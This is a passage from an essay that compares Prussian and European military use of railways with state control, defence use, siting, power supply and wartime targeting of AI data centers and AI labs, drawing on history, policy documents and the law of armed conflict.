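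State ownership would help defense because an army with its own chips would not have to take them from a hospital or a bank during a crisis. The German Empire had a similar arrangement in Alsace-Lorraine, where it owned the railways nearest to France. But idle equipment is expensive, which is why armies relied on commercial railways. A public data center large enough for a war would therefore need civilian users in peacetime, and they would lose access when war came.

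The state would also need an AI model to run on its machines. It could license one from a developer, on the developer's terms, or use an open model, which anyone can download. Open models usually trail the best ones by some months, but they may be good enough for much military work. jhallard, a former technical employee of a leading lab, notes in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that armed forces often value reliability above the latest performance, though not in areas such as cyberwarfare, where a small lead matters.

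### Control without ownership

*Soft Nationalization*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes owning advanced AI from controlling it. It predicts that the US government may gain a good deal of control over hacking tools, weapons and Chinese access to AI while owning little or none of the companies, and that the government will interfere less with their commercial products.

The Cairo Review describes how state control of AI companies could develop in stages. The government would first require reports and tests of new models. It would then set conditions on their release and have a say over who may use the riskiest ones. Later it would bring companies into classified work and direct some of their computing capacity. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers can voluntarily give the government access to a new model for 30 days before release. The order rejected compulsory licensing.

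The government has already gone further than the order. It temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 because officials believed that users could get around the model's safeguards. Anthropic objected that the problem was limited and that the government had given no specifics. Amazon's cloud business, which rents out computers, had reportedly alerted officials and so helped to decide whether another company could sell its product. The Cairo Review concludes that nobody has settled who has the authority to hold back a model.

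China already works in much this way, and the article calls its approach "state steering". Officials register models, allocate computing capacity, direct state purchasing and use Communist Party channels inside companies. They could seize a lab more easily than Washington could, but they have less reason to, and a seizure might drive away the engineers who made the lab valuable.

Railways offer a better precedent for soft nationalization than for state purchase, at least for defense, because the Prussian army carried out its 1870 mobilization without the state owning the whole network. But the army could not make a poor company pay for a second track. Similarly, a government that wants a secure data center or a classified version of a model will probably have to pay for it.

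### The case against, and the replies

R Street opposes every version of state ownership in AI. It sees markets as a way to discover which ideas work, and thinks officials with a stake in AI companies would have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support. Some of today's leading AI firms were unknown to the public a few years ago, and a government choosing favorites then would probably have missed them.

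The history behind this argument is mostly American. The economist Alfred Kahn wrote in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry's performance comes to protect the companies it relies on. President Jimmy Carter later appointed Kahn to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and fares. Kahn concluded that the board was so captive to the airlines that the best remedy was to abolish it. According to R Street, licensing and price controls in broadcasting and communications protected regional and national monopolies for much of the twentieth century. On state-owned companies, R Street cites reports from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, that describe political interference, unclear responsibility and opportunities for patronage.

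R Street also argues that private investment gave the United States its lead in computing, and that copying the central control favored by authoritarian governments would lose that lead. It warns that because people ask AI models about politics, officials with power over a company could influence the answers. It cites Brendan Carr, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who threatened broadcasters' licenses over their coverage of the Iran war. R Street would instead address worries about AI with broad taxes and rules that apply to every company.

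The Civil Aeronautics Board is an awkward example for judging state ownership because it never owned an airline. Kahn's evidence concerns closely supervised private companies, so it weighs more against soft nationalization than against government purchase. Schneier and Sanders respond to the charge of stagnation by citing public institutions that innovated in spaceflight, telecommunications and nuclear power. The government was the main customer for much of that work, so these examples are a fair model for military AI but a weaker one for a product that ordinary people choose every day.

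Railway history partly supports R Street's position. Bogart found that nationalization slowed the growth of networks, and Prussia's treasury came to depend on high railway earnings. The history is no guide to the objection about speech, which seems to me the strongest one against outright ownership, because railways did not produce the newspapers they carried. R Street's own remedy of taxes and general rules may spread the wealth from AI and limit its dangers, but it does not guarantee an army access to AI.

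### How well the Prussian purchase fits

Prussia bought railways, which last much longer than AI chips. If a railway line wears out in 50 years and a chip in five, about 2 percent of the line must be replaced each year, compared with 20 percent of the chips. A government that bought $100 billion of chips would then have to spend $20 billion a year to keep the same number working, while its rivals installed better ones. Models become outdated even faster, and jhallard expects one to fall behind the leaders within a quarter. The land, buildings and power connections of a data center can last for decades, and are the part of the AI industry most like a railway.

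Prussia also bought its railways late. The main lines were in place by 1879, and private companies in the Ruhr had built more than trade needed. The state went on adding branch lines, but it knew roughly what it was buying. AI companies are still building, so a government that bought a large one now would take on its construction costs, and the slowdown that Bogart found would do more damage than it did to a largely finished network.

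Freight revenue paid for Prussia's purchase of private railways. Individual companies' dividends had fluctuated sharply in the 1870s, but coal and grain still had to be moved every year, and an owner of many lines could offset a bad year on one with a good year on another. AI companies have no comparable record of dependable income. Schneier and Sanders doubt that the leading ones will ever be sustainably profitable, so they expect a chance to nationalize them.

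Railways also kept much of their value when they changed hands because the tracks stayed in place, whereas much of an AI lab's value lies in a small number of researchers who can leave. In jhallard's imagined example, the government forces a lab to change its model, a few senior people resign, and investors lower their valuation of the company. The government then guarantees the company's computing contracts in return for board seats. Customers move to competitors, and the government ends up controlling a lab that has fallen behind. The example shows how a takeover could fail, but not how often one would. It also depends on the researchers having somewhere better to go, which would be less likely if the government took over every leading American lab at once.

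### What a purchase would cost

Prussia bought its railways company by company over several years, so there was no single price, but the ministers' figures for 1877 allow a rough estimate of what the private lines were worth. Private managements ran 9,648 of the kingdom's 17,948 km, or 54 percent. Freight revenue that year was 373 million marks, and 54 percent of that is about 200 million. If half of that remained after running costs, the private lines earned about 100 million marks a year for their shareholders and lenders. At 25 times earnings, the multiple that the law of 1838 applied to dividends, they were worth 2.5 billion marks. The share left after running costs is a guess, and the estimate leaves out passenger fares, so the real figure could easily have been a third higher or lower.

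Economic historians estimate that German national income was roughly 17 billion marks around 1880. Prussia had about 60 percent of the population, so its income was perhaps 10 billion marks. US output in 2025 was about $31 trillion.

| What the state would acquire | Value | One year's national income or output | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prussia's private railways, about 1880 | 2.5 billion marks | 10 billion marks | 25% |
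| All of OpenAI, valuation of March 2026 | $852 billion | $31 trillion | 2.7% |
| Half of the largest US AI companies, Senator Sanders's estimate of June 2026 | $7 trillion | $31 trillion | 23% |

By this measure, buying OpenAI would cost the United States about a ninth of what Prussia paid for the railways. But Prussia got more than half of a national network, while OpenAI is one of several competing developers. Public ownership of half the industry would be about as large a step as the Prussian purchase, although Senator Sanders would take the shares through a tax, so their current owners would bear the cost.

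Buying OpenAI alone would be new for Washington. Its $852 billion valuation is 32 times the $26.7 billion that the government had committed to its thirty deals by July 2026. If the Treasury borrowed the full amount at 4 percent, it would owe about $34 billion a year in interest. Prussia could expect freight revenue to cover its payments to former shareholders, but American taxpayers would have to cover this interest until OpenAI made enough profit to do so. The law of 1838 priced a railway by its past dividends, and by that rule a company that had never paid one would cost nothing. Almost all of OpenAI's valuation therefore reflects profits that investors expect it to make in the future.

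## Building and guarding railways and data centers for military use

A government can influence where others build a network and how much it can carry without buying it. Throughout the railway age, European armies lobbied for particular routes and extra track, insisted on forts at important bridges, and later raised their own troops to repair and wreck lines. The United States now does something similar for data centers, mainly by offering land, quicker permits and help with electricity.

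### Lines the army wanted

A strategic line is a railway that a state builds or enlarges mainly because its army wants it. Pratt credits the first definite proposal for one to Friedrich Harkort, a Westphalian industrialist who had fought in the Napoleonic Wars. In 1833 Harkort argued that a railway down the right bank of the Rhine, from Mainz to Wesel, would let defenders reach any crossing point before a French army could cross. Officials dismissed his ideas as "nonsensical fancies". Nine years later Carl Eduard Pönitz published a plan for a network serving the whole of Germany, with lines to both the French and the Russian frontiers. His model was Belgium, a young state whose railways helped both its trade and its defense.

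Commercial interests still determined where most lines went. In France, mixed commissions (*commissions mixtes*) representing public and private interests ruled on the routes of new lines. The military history site Weapons and Warfare describes three-way quarrels in which the companies wanted the most profitable route, the War Ministry wanted the one most useful to the army, and the Finance Ministry worried about the extra cost. The army won several of these disputes and lost others. Prussian officers wanted lines protected by fortresses, well back from the frontier, and across any river from the likely enemy. One of their clearest successes was the Ostbahn, a state-built line that could carry troops to and from the north-east.

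Officers also cared about how much a line could carry. On a single track, trains full of soldiers have to wait at passing places for the empty trains coming back, so a second track can at least double the traffic. An anonymous Prussian officer complained in 1868 that only a quarter of Prussian lines had two tracks, compared with more than two-thirds of French ones. French stations also had more space, and French companies had more wagons. France was still defeated in the war of 1870, when its army failed to organize the traffic.

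Stations mattered because a troop train took a long time to empty. By 1914 such a train was about 500 m long and carried horses, carts and guns as well as men. It needed a long platform or ramp, and a siding to keep the empty wagons out of the next train's way. A single German army corps filled about 140 trains. In the years before the war, small stations near the Belgian border acquired platforms and sidings far larger than their local traffic required.

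Some strategic lines made no commercial sense. Between 1887 and 1890 the German Empire helped pay for a railway through the Wutach valley in Baden, because the existing route crossed Swiss territory, where German troops could not go. Few civilian passengers or goods ever needed the new line. The two ends of its hardest section are 9.6 km apart on the map and differ in height by 231 m, so a direct line would have climbed at 2.4 percent. Engineers used loops and a spiral tunnel to lengthen the track to about 25 km and keep the climb below 1 percent, which let a locomotive pull roughly twice the weight.

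Governments also helped finance lines in other countries. In 1913 France agreed to let Russia borrow up to 500 million francs a year in Paris for five years, on condition that Russia built strategic railways toward Germany. War began the next summer, before the program had added much to the network. A government that waits for a crisis to request a railway or a large power plant will get it several years too late.

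### Bridges, gauges and the enemy's trains

A railway that carries an army to the frontier can also carry an invader into the country. Pratt quotes the British field marshal Lord Kitchener, who wrote that Australia's inland railways were of little use for defense but might be of considerable value to an enemy who controlled the sea.

German governments guarded against this by protecting railway bridges over the Rhine with forts and towers. The bridge at Kehl, opposite Strasbourg, opened in 1861 with a movable span at each end, so that either side could break the crossing on its own. When war began in July 1870, German engineers blew up their own end. This kept France from using the bridge, but Germany could no longer use it either.

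Russia's broad gauge had a similar drawback. Russian rails lay five feet apart, 3.5 inches wider than Germany's standard gauge. Russia settled on this width in the 1840s on the advice of an American engineer, George Washington Whistler, when many railways in the American South also used it, though popular accounts often describe it as a defense against invasion. German trains could not run on Russian track, so an invader had to capture Russian engines and wagons or move one rail inward, mile after mile.

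Russia's broad gauge delayed invaders but seldom stopped them. In 1886, after months of preparation, railways in the American South moved one rail inward on about 11,500 miles of line in two days. German railway troops converted thousands of kilometers of track in Poland and the Baltic provinces during the First World War, though under much worse conditions. The broad gauge also hampered Russia's own offensives. In 1877, Russian soldiers and supplies on their way to fight the Ottoman Empire had to change trains at the Romanian border, and in August 1914 Russian locomotives could not follow the armies into East Prussia.

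### Railway troops

Pratt traces the first organized corps for restoring, running and destroying railways to the American Civil War. Prussia created its own version, the Field Railway Section, in 1866, on the eve of its war with Austria. This repair unit was separate from the staff office that planned troop transport, and it combined army engineers with civilian railwaymen. It could relay track that the retreating Austrians had torn up, but it could do little about the Austrian fortresses in Bohemia whose guns covered the main lines.

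These units existed only in wartime, and in 1870 the Germans had to assemble them again. Pratt called the supposed perfection of German railway transport in the Franco-Prussian War "one of the fictions of history". The French fortress of Metz blocked the main line, so the Germans built a bypass of about 36 km around it in roughly seven weeks. The bypass lost most of its purpose soon after it opened, when Metz surrendered at the end of October. Farther west, French engineers had blown up the tunnel at Nanteuil, on the line to Paris. The Germans tried to clear it, but the ground kept collapsing, so they laid a diversion around the hill. The direct line stayed closed for about two months while their army besieged Paris.

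In 1871 the army made the troops a permanent railway battalion. Soldiers cannot learn to run trains from a manual, so from 1875 the battalion operated its own line south of Berlin for practice, carrying paying passengers as well as guns for the army's firing range.

### The cost of guarding captured lines

By the later stages of the war of 1870–71, the Germans were using up to 100,000 men to guard some 2,000 miles of French railway, or about 50 men per mile. If they worked in three shifts, one man was on duty for about every 100 yards of track. The force was more than a fifth as large as the 462,000 men Germany had massed on the frontier at the start of the war. As the armies advanced, they had more track to guard and fewer soldiers available to fight.

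Even so, the guards could not protect every bridge and stretch of track. In January 1871 French irregulars blew up a railway bridge over the Moselle at Fontenoy, far behind the front. The Germans burned the village and fined the region 10 million francs. They also put well-known French residents on locomotives, so that anyone who derailed a train would risk killing a neighbor. The British army gave a similar order in South Africa in 1900 and soon withdrew it. The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 bans taking hostages and using civilians to shield military objects.

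### Land and permits for data centers

An army needed railways that went where it was going, but a data center can serve users thousands of kilometers away. The US government has therefore had little reason to argue with companies about exactly where to build data centers, and has mostly tried to help them build faster in the United States.

In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed the order *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). It covers AI data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new electricity, and the transmission lines, power equipment and chip factories they depend on. A project qualifies if it adds more than 100 megawatts of demand, has a sponsor that has committed at least $500 million, protects national security, or is designated by one of four cabinet secretaries, including the defense secretary.

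Qualifying projects may get loans, grants, tax incentives or agreements to buy their output, and they get lighter environmental review. If federal money covers less than half of a project's cost, agencies presume that the government does not control the project, and the money alone does not trigger a review under the main federal environmental law. The order told the Interior and Energy departments to offer sites on federal land. It also told the defense secretary, when he considers it necessary or desirable, to find suitable sites on military bases and lease them competitively.

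The Energy Department had already asked companies in April 2025 how they would use its land, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The day after the order, the department named four sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. In October the Air Force invited companies to bid for leases on about 3,100 acres across five bases.

A developer on federal land may avoid much local opposition, because local zoning laws generally do not apply to public infrastructure there. The AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* asks Congress to close this gap for any project that draws on local water or regional power lines. The institute, a critic of the large AI companies, also wants every data center on federal land to be publicly owned and closed to weapons research. Its proposal would keep the armed forces out of facilities that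 the order justifies partly on national security grounds.

The 2025 order itself gives the armed forces no claim on the computers, so a company that builds a data center under it can rent all of the capacity to commercial customers. By contrast, the Pacific Railway Act of 1862 gave the US government preference in using the subsidized lines, and Article 47 of the German constitution required every line to carry troops. The Defense Department could bargain for reserved capacity when it leases land on a base, since such leases should support its "mission needs" under the order. It has less to bargain with when a data center is on private land.

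### Electricity

In April 2026 the president issued two determinations under the Defense Production Act, the 1950 law that lets him put defense orders first and fund production needed for defense. According to *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout* (Sofi, 2026), one declared grid equipment and its supply chains essential to national defense because the strained power grid posed an increasing threat. The other found that financing risks, regulatory delays and market barriers were holding up large energy projects that defense required.

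Both determinations rest on Section 303 of the act, which lets the government buy equipment, or commit to buying it, to persuade manufacturers to expand once the president has made such a finding. A transformer maker that doubts demand will last can then build a second factory with a guaranteed customer. The finding alone does not get anything built, determine who may connect to the grid, or override state decisions. Priority orders fall under another part of the act.

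Prussian generals wanted second tracks that ordinary trade would not pay for. American defense planners instead face commercial demand for electricity so large that arms factories may have to compete for power. The problem is worst in PJM, the regional power market that serves more than 67 million people in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC. The region contains 55 percent of US titanium capacity, half of aluminum capacity and 31 percent of steel capacity, according to an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies that Sofi cites. Companies plan 48.5 gigawatts of data centers there, about 30 percent of the region's peak demand in the summer of 2025.

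Customers have begun paying for power for data centers that have not yet opened. PJM buys promises of power through its market up to three years ahead, based on forecasts of demand. Developers sometimes ask several utilities to connect the same project before choosing a site, so one data center can appear in the forecasts more than once. PJM now screens for these duplicates. The market's independent monitor calculated that an auction for 2027–28 cost about $16.4 billion and would have cost about $6.5 billion less without data centers. Data centers that had not yet opened accounted for about $6.2 billion of that difference, or 95 percent. The estimate is rough because the auction had a price floor and ceiling, and the monitor assumed that the supply of power would stay much the same.

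Technology companies signed a White House pledge in March 2026 to pay the full cost of the power and infrastructure they need. But federal regulators and grid operators oversee the wholesale power market, while states largely set what households pay. No institution can hold a company to its pledge in both areas. Less than three months after the April determinations, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York imposed a one-year moratorium on new hyperscale (very large) data centers. Her order said New Yorkers should not pay for transmission lines built for customers who might never arrive.

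Sofi argues that this dispute over cost now limits the buildout, as physical shortages do. Prussia's government ran into the same difficulty over second tracks in the 1870s.

### Drones over the Gulf

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The next day Iranian drones struck two data centers in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. A third Amazon facility, in Bahrain, was damaged when a drone landed nearby. Amazon reported structural damage, disrupted power and water damage from firefighting (Fortune, 2026). *Clouds of war* (2026), a commentary from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, calls the attacks the first documented case of armed forces deliberately targeting commercial data centers like these.

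Cloud providers divide each region into separate zones so that if one fails, the others can take over. This protects customers against a fire or a power cut, but drone strikes badly impaired two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirati region and one in Bahrain, according to *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026). People in the Emirates lost access to banking and food-delivery apps. Amazon said at the time that it expected a prolonged recovery (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026).

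Further Iranian attacks damaged Amazon's sites in Bahrain later in March and in April, according to SMEX, a digital rights group based in Lebanon. SMEX also cites civil society reports that US and Israeli forces hit at least two data centers in Tehran, one reportedly linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. In July the Guards claimed another strike on Amazon in Bahrain, this time with cruise missiles. Bahraini officials said they had intercepted the attack, Amazon did not confirm any damage, and its public dashboards showed no change in service, according to International Business Times (*Iran Claims Cruise Missile Strike Amazon Data Infrastructure In Bahrain*, 2026).

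Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reports that damaged facilities in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline more than six months after the first strikes, and that Amazon had given no date for finishing repairs. German railway troops needed about two months to bypass the Nanteuil tunnel, one of their worst failures. A data center is much harder to rebuild than a stretch of track, but its customers can move elsewhere more easily. Amazon told them to move their data to other regions, while the army outside Paris had no other direct line.

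The same article reports that the attacks have complicated the Emirates' plan to become a center for AI. The government had announced a planned 5-gigawatt data-center complex, and OpenAI was to take a fifth of its capacity. By September OpenAI had not signed a lease. Prussian officers, who wanted railways behind a river and well back from the frontier, would have objected to putting so much valuable equipment within drone range of a hostile state. Commercial developers had gone to the Emirates for energy, capital and customers.

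Defending such sites takes up military resources. UNIDIR notes that some data centers are as large as small cities, and that their owners prepare for hackers and natural disasters but cannot stop a drone. Gulf governments have to use their air defenses for that. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, an analysis from a British defense institute, lists the depletion of those air defenses among the benefits Iran could expect from the attacks. In that respect the attacks resembled the French raids of 1870–71, which tied up far more German soldiers than they killed.

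### When a civilian facility becomes a lawful target

The law of war divides objects into two classes, military objectives, which armed forces may attack, and civilian objects, which they may not. The definition comes from a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined the protocol, but governments and lawyers accept its definition as customary law that applies to everyone. An object becomes a military objective only if it passes two tests at the time of the attack:

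1. Its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action.
2. Destroying, capturing or neutralizing it offers the attacker a definite military advantage.

Railways are the established example of a civilian network that can pass both tests. In 1956 the Red Cross proposed a list of military objectives that included railway lines "of fundamental military importance". A committee quoted that list when it reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the ICTY, the United Nations war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. *Targeting Enemy Logistics*, a March 2026 legal essay in Just Security, reports general agreement that transport infrastructure qualifies when an army uses it.

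Lawyers disagree about whether a railway that no army is currently using is a lawful target. Dinstein's *Legitimate Military Objectives* counts main lines and marshaling yards as military by their nature, which would make them targets throughout a war. Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* (July 2026) rejects this. It says a main line becomes a target through its use or intended use, and regains protection once troops have stopped using it and there is no good reason to expect them to use it again. It also says an attacker must judge each bridge or building separately and may not treat a whole transport network as one target.

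Dinstein's example of a target by use is the fleet of Paris taxis that the French army requisitioned to carry reserves to the Marne in September 1914. A cloud data center is more like those taxis than like a barracks, which is a target by nature. The data center becomes a target if, for instance, it processes intelligence or runs military AI for an enemy. Dinstein does list computer centers as targets by nature, but only those that serve military command.

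Under the first test, the particular building must serve military action, so a contract between Amazon and a military is not enough, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. Amazon is one of four companies that provide cloud services to the US armed forces under a contract worth $9 billion, but nobody has shown publicly that any armed force used the sites Iran struck. US rules generally require contractors to keep military data inside the United States or on Defense Department premises, unless an official authorizes otherwise. According to the essay, if the Gulf sites had a military role, it was more likely to be running AI, which is delayed by distance, than storing data.

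That storage rule is partly like Russia's gauge. It keeps military data where an enemy can less easily reach it, but it also makes commercial computers near American forces abroad less useful to them.

Under the prevailing view, an object counts as civilian if an attacker doubts whether it is military. Iranian state television said the strikes were meant to identify the data centers' role in supporting enemy military and intelligence work, but an attacker has to establish that role before firing. Scaring off investors or putting pressure on Gulf governments would not count as a military advantage. US doctrine also counts objects that help an enemy sustain a war as military targets, such as oil exports that pay for it, but most states reject this because almost any profitable business would then qualify.

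Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) concludes that the Iranian attacks were likely war crimes. Just Security's more cautious essay on the strikes says they were unlawful if no armed force used the sites or was almost certain to, but that public evidence cannot settle that question. The facts known so far better support the second position, although Iran's stated reason for the attacks counts against it.

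### Mixed civilian and military use

If an army uses part of a data center, the prevailing view is that the whole building becomes a military objective, including servers that hold only hospital records. Mike Waltz, the US ambassador to the United Nations, went further in defending American strikes in Iran, saying that any infrastructure "being commingled" to move military hardware was a legitimate target. Just Security's *On Ambassador Waltz’s Defense of Potential Law of War Violations* argues that this is only partly correct, because whether a site has shared use is one of several questions an attacker has to answer.

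The rule of proportionality also prohibits striking a military objective if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. When the United States and Israel consider a single building a lawful target, they do not count damage to its civilian parts, but the International Committee of the Red Cross does. This difference rarely matters for a railway bridge, which is one object with one function, but it could decide whether an attack on a data center with thousands of separate customers is legal.

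If military data is backed up in several places, destroying one data center gains the attacker little and so justifies less harm to civilians. That harm includes the physical effects of lost services, such as when a hospital system fails, but not the inconvenience of a broken banking app. An attacker can seldom know which services a data center supports, because cloud providers keep that secret for good security reasons.

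Governments that use commercial computers must also take feasible steps to keep civilians and civilian property out of harm's way, which may mean separating military computing from civilian computing. South Korea keeps sensitive defense data in a separate center, and North Korea's 2017 attack on it did not disrupt civilian services. Amazon makes self-contained modular data centers for the Defense Department. If separation is impractical, an army can at least avoid using buildings that serve hospitals and banks.

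Separating military from civilian use costs money and reduces performance. Israel has argued that commercial clouds give its forces capabilities that state-owned data centers could not. Armies relied on commercial railways for a similar reason. A railway could separate troop trains from passenger trains by running them at different times, but a cloud provider usually spreads its customers' work across shared machines to keep the machines busy.

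UNIDIR also discusses the legal status of data center staff. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities, and it is unsettled whether running a data center for an army could count as doing so. As armies come to depend on equipment that only its makers can maintain, more civilian engineers may have to work near the fighting. The German army dealt with a similar problem in 1871 by putting its railway repairmen in uniform, whereas Amazon's technicians in Bahrain are civilians.

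## Railway sections and line commissions: how armies planned with civilian railways

An army could make little use of second tracks and long platforms unless someone had decided in advance which trains would run on them. Officers knew which regiments had to move and railwaymen knew what a line could carry, but few people knew both. From the 1860s Prussia put officers and railway officials together in small offices that planned troop movements in peacetime, while the railways continued their normal business.

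### The Railway Section

The Prussian army learned that it needed such planning in 1850, when it called up about half a million men for a war with Austria that never came. The General Staff wanted to send them to the frontier by train but had arranged almost nothing with the railways. *Prussian Absorption of U.S. Lessons in the Military Uses of Railroads* (Kelley 2022), a thesis by an American officer, describes regiments that lost their equipment, soldiers and supplies piling up at the last stations, and battalions that shuttled between stations and found no food when they arrived. Kelley adds that Austria's own move by rail that year went smoothly and persuaded the Prussians to try again. If Kelley means the 26-day move to the Silesian frontier, it was smooth only in comparison with the Prussian one.

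The General Staff was slow to act on the lesson. It issued its first instructions for moving large forces by train in 1858, a year after Moltke became its chief. Moltke had sat on the board of the Berlin–Hamburg railway in the 1840s and risked his savings on it. In 1859 the army began yearly exercises with trains, and that summer a corps in Posen, a remote province with few roads, completed a practice mobilization in 29 days. The war ministry also ordered that passenger carriages have removable benches and freight wagons removable partitions, so that railways could quickly convert them for troops and horses.

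In 1864 Moltke created the Railway Section, the General Staff office that gathered railway data and prepared troop transport, and put Major Hermann von Wartensleben in charge. Pratt and Kelley both give 1864. Some accounts give 1860, possibly because Moltke reorganized the army's "train battalions" that year, but "train" there meant a column of horse-drawn supply wagons.

Both writers also credit the American Civil War with inspiring the Section. Kelley says the news came from Captain Justus Scheibert, an engineer whom the General Staff had sent to observe the war. Scheibert seems an unlikely source, since he admired the Confederates for carrying few supplies and thought the Union's elaborate system for feeding its armies was a hindrance. Prussia also had its own reasons for creating the Section, above all the fiasco of 1850. Since 1861 Wartensleben had represented Prussia on a commission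 that coordinated the military use of railways among the German states, so the American example probably encouraged a change that was already under way.

American influence is easier to trace in spring 1866, when Moltke's staff read the published report of Daniel McCallum, who had run the Union's military railroads, and copied his repair corps on a small scale. Kelley argues that Prussia absorbed only part of what the Americans had learned. In 1864 the Union general William Sherman had supplied more than 100,000 men for months over one railroad through Georgia. Prussian generals planned for short wars near home, and many of them regarded supply as work for clerks, so they studied how to reach the frontier by rail and thought much less about feeding an army beyond it.

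### The Executive Commission of 1866

In the Danish war of 1864, the army found it depended on railway companies to load, run and unload its trains. As war with Austria approached in 1866, Moltke proposed a two-man Executive Commission in Berlin to manage military traffic. Wartensleben, who represented the General Staff, made sure the army's trains went first. Theodor Weishaupt, who represented the ministry that oversaw commerce and railways, was there to stop the army from demanding things the railways could not physically do.

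Under them, each main route had a line commission made up of a staff officer and a senior railway official. The two men passed the army's demands to the railway, supervised trains and stations, chose the stops and arranged meals for the troops.

Between 16 May and 5 June 1866, according to Kelley, trains took 197,000 men, 55,000 horses and 5,300 wagons to the frontier. Planning was only one reason for this speed. In his April 1866 *Memorandum on a Possible War between Prussia and Austria*, Moltke counted on five railway lines to assemble the army in 25 days and expected the Austrians, with a single line into Bohemia, to need 45. Austria was also slower because its government, fearing revolts, stationed regiments away from their home provinces, so men who were called up had to cross the empire to join their units.

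The commission did less well once the fighting began. Each company still controlled its own wagons and took no interest in shortages elsewhere. Orders passed through several offices before reaching the people who had to carry them out, and some special trains carried only a few hundred men. One East Prussian battalion left in exactly the wrong direction, and supplies blocked the stations behind the army. Prussia had planned the journey to the frontier, but after that nobody was in charge of the railways as a whole.

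### The secret regulation and the concentration of 1870

After the war a committee of staff officers and railway officials, supervised by Moltke, wrote a new regulation to fix these faults. The king approved it on 2 May 1867 and most of the other German states adopted it. They kept it secret until the war with France in 1870.

The regulation set up a Central Commission of officers and senior civil servants, which included the two-man Executive Commission. In wartime, line commissions would work from the main centers of railway traffic. They would draw up the final timetables, choose each train's route and decide where soldiers would get coffee. Every army corps would have a railway line to itself, with a large halt every 100 to 125 miles for feeding men, watering horses and repairing wagons.

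Germany tested the plan in 1870. Between 24 July and 3 August, by Pratt's figures, about 1,200 trains on nine lines carried 350,000 men, 87,000 horses and 8,400 guns and road vehicles toward the French frontier. Each line ran an average of about 12 trains a day, or one every two hours.

| | 1866, against Austria | 1870, against France |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the movement | 21 days | 11 days |
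| Railway lines | 5 | 9 |
| Men carried | 197,000 | 350,000 |
| Men per day | 9,400 | 31,800 |
| Men per line per day | 1,900 | 3,500 |
| Trains per line per day | 8 (planned) | 12 |

In 1870 the Germans moved more than three times as many men per day as in 1866. They used nine lines instead of five, three of them for the southern army, which increased the daily total by a factor of 1.8. The rest of the gain came from running 50 percent more trains on each line and putting more men on each train. Those two improvements are the best measure of what four years of planning had achieved, though better railways may explain part of them.

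Some trains ran late. Pratt cites William Balck, a German writer on tactics, on the delays along one of the nine routes. Troops bound for Giessen arrived 11 hours late and got their first warm food after 21 hours of travel. The timetable allowed 40 hours for the journey to Homburg and Neunkirchen, near the frontier. The first train kept to it, but the next took 90 hours. With a train every two hours, one that ran 50 hours late could hold up as many as 25 others if no siding was free. Pratt nonetheless conceded that this part of the plan had worked remarkably well on the whole.

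The regulation broke down in the weeks that followed. It put the railways behind each army under an inspector-general of communications, who was also responsible for roads, telegraphs, post, hospitals, horses and prisoners. There were also too few lines for each corps to have its own, and no office was responsible for allocating them. During the war the Germans transferred control of the railways to the Executive Commission at royal headquarters. This helped, but railwaymen still received conflicting orders from several authorities, each legally entitled to give them.

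### France before and after the defeat

Although its railways were better equipped, France had no office like the Railway Section in 1870. According to Weapons and Warfare, every transfer of men or stores from one company's line to another's produced a great deal of paperwork. One French general arrived at Belfort and telegraphed that he could find neither his brigade nor his divisional commander, and did not know where his regiments were. The railway companies had brought him to the right town, but the army had no plan that put him on the same route as his men.

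In July 1869 Marshal Adolphe Niel, the French war minister, set up a central commission that would have let the army take control of the railways in wartime. He died the next month, and the commission was largely forgotten by the time war came. It had relied on one minister's drive, whereas Prussia's Railway Section had a permanent staff whose careers depended on the work.

In 1872 the French government created a standing commission of officers and railway experts to prepare the railways for war. Later laws and decrees gave each large network its own commission, which paired a staff officer with a technical member, usually the company's general manager. Prussia had a similar arrangement, but France adopted it without buying the main companies, and five of the six largest were still private when war began in August 1914. Pratt judged that French and British railways had served their armies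 as well as German railways had served theirs. He admitted that much was still secret, but the French armies did assemble on time.

### The reforms of 1872 and 1899

The German regulation of July 1872 was a response to the failures of the war with France. It moved responsibility for railways from the overworked route authorities to a new military department. In wartime a single inspector-general, who reported to the chief of the General Staff, would coordinate the railways with the other lines of communication. The army also wanted to stop bargaining with civilians during a war, because in 1870 it had to deal with nine ministries of commerce and about fifty railway companies.

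The same regulation divided the railways into two zones, a division that lasted until 1914. Soldiers would run the lines in or near the fighting, where the regular staff could not work. Farther back, the regular staff would keep running the trains and could carry ordinary traffic wherever the army left room for it. A military director of field railways set the boundary between the zones in agreement with his superiors.

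More regulations followed, notably in 1878 and 1888. By then the rules covered almost everything, but few of the officers and railwaymen who would have to apply them had studied them. A shorter regulation of January 1899 fixed this problem before it had led to a defeat. It repealed some of the old rules, rearranged the rest and defined who was responsible for what. Under the revised system, every officer involved in railway transport had a recognized deputy.

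Pratt counts 20 line commissions in 1899 and 21 from 1904. *Railroads During Mobilization* gives 26 by 1914, either because the army had added more or because the two counts cover different territory. By then the army no longer treated the two members of each commission as equals. A field officer commanded, ideally one who had served in the General Staff's railway department (formerly the Railway Section), and a senior official from the regional railway was second in charge.

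### How the army built its timetable

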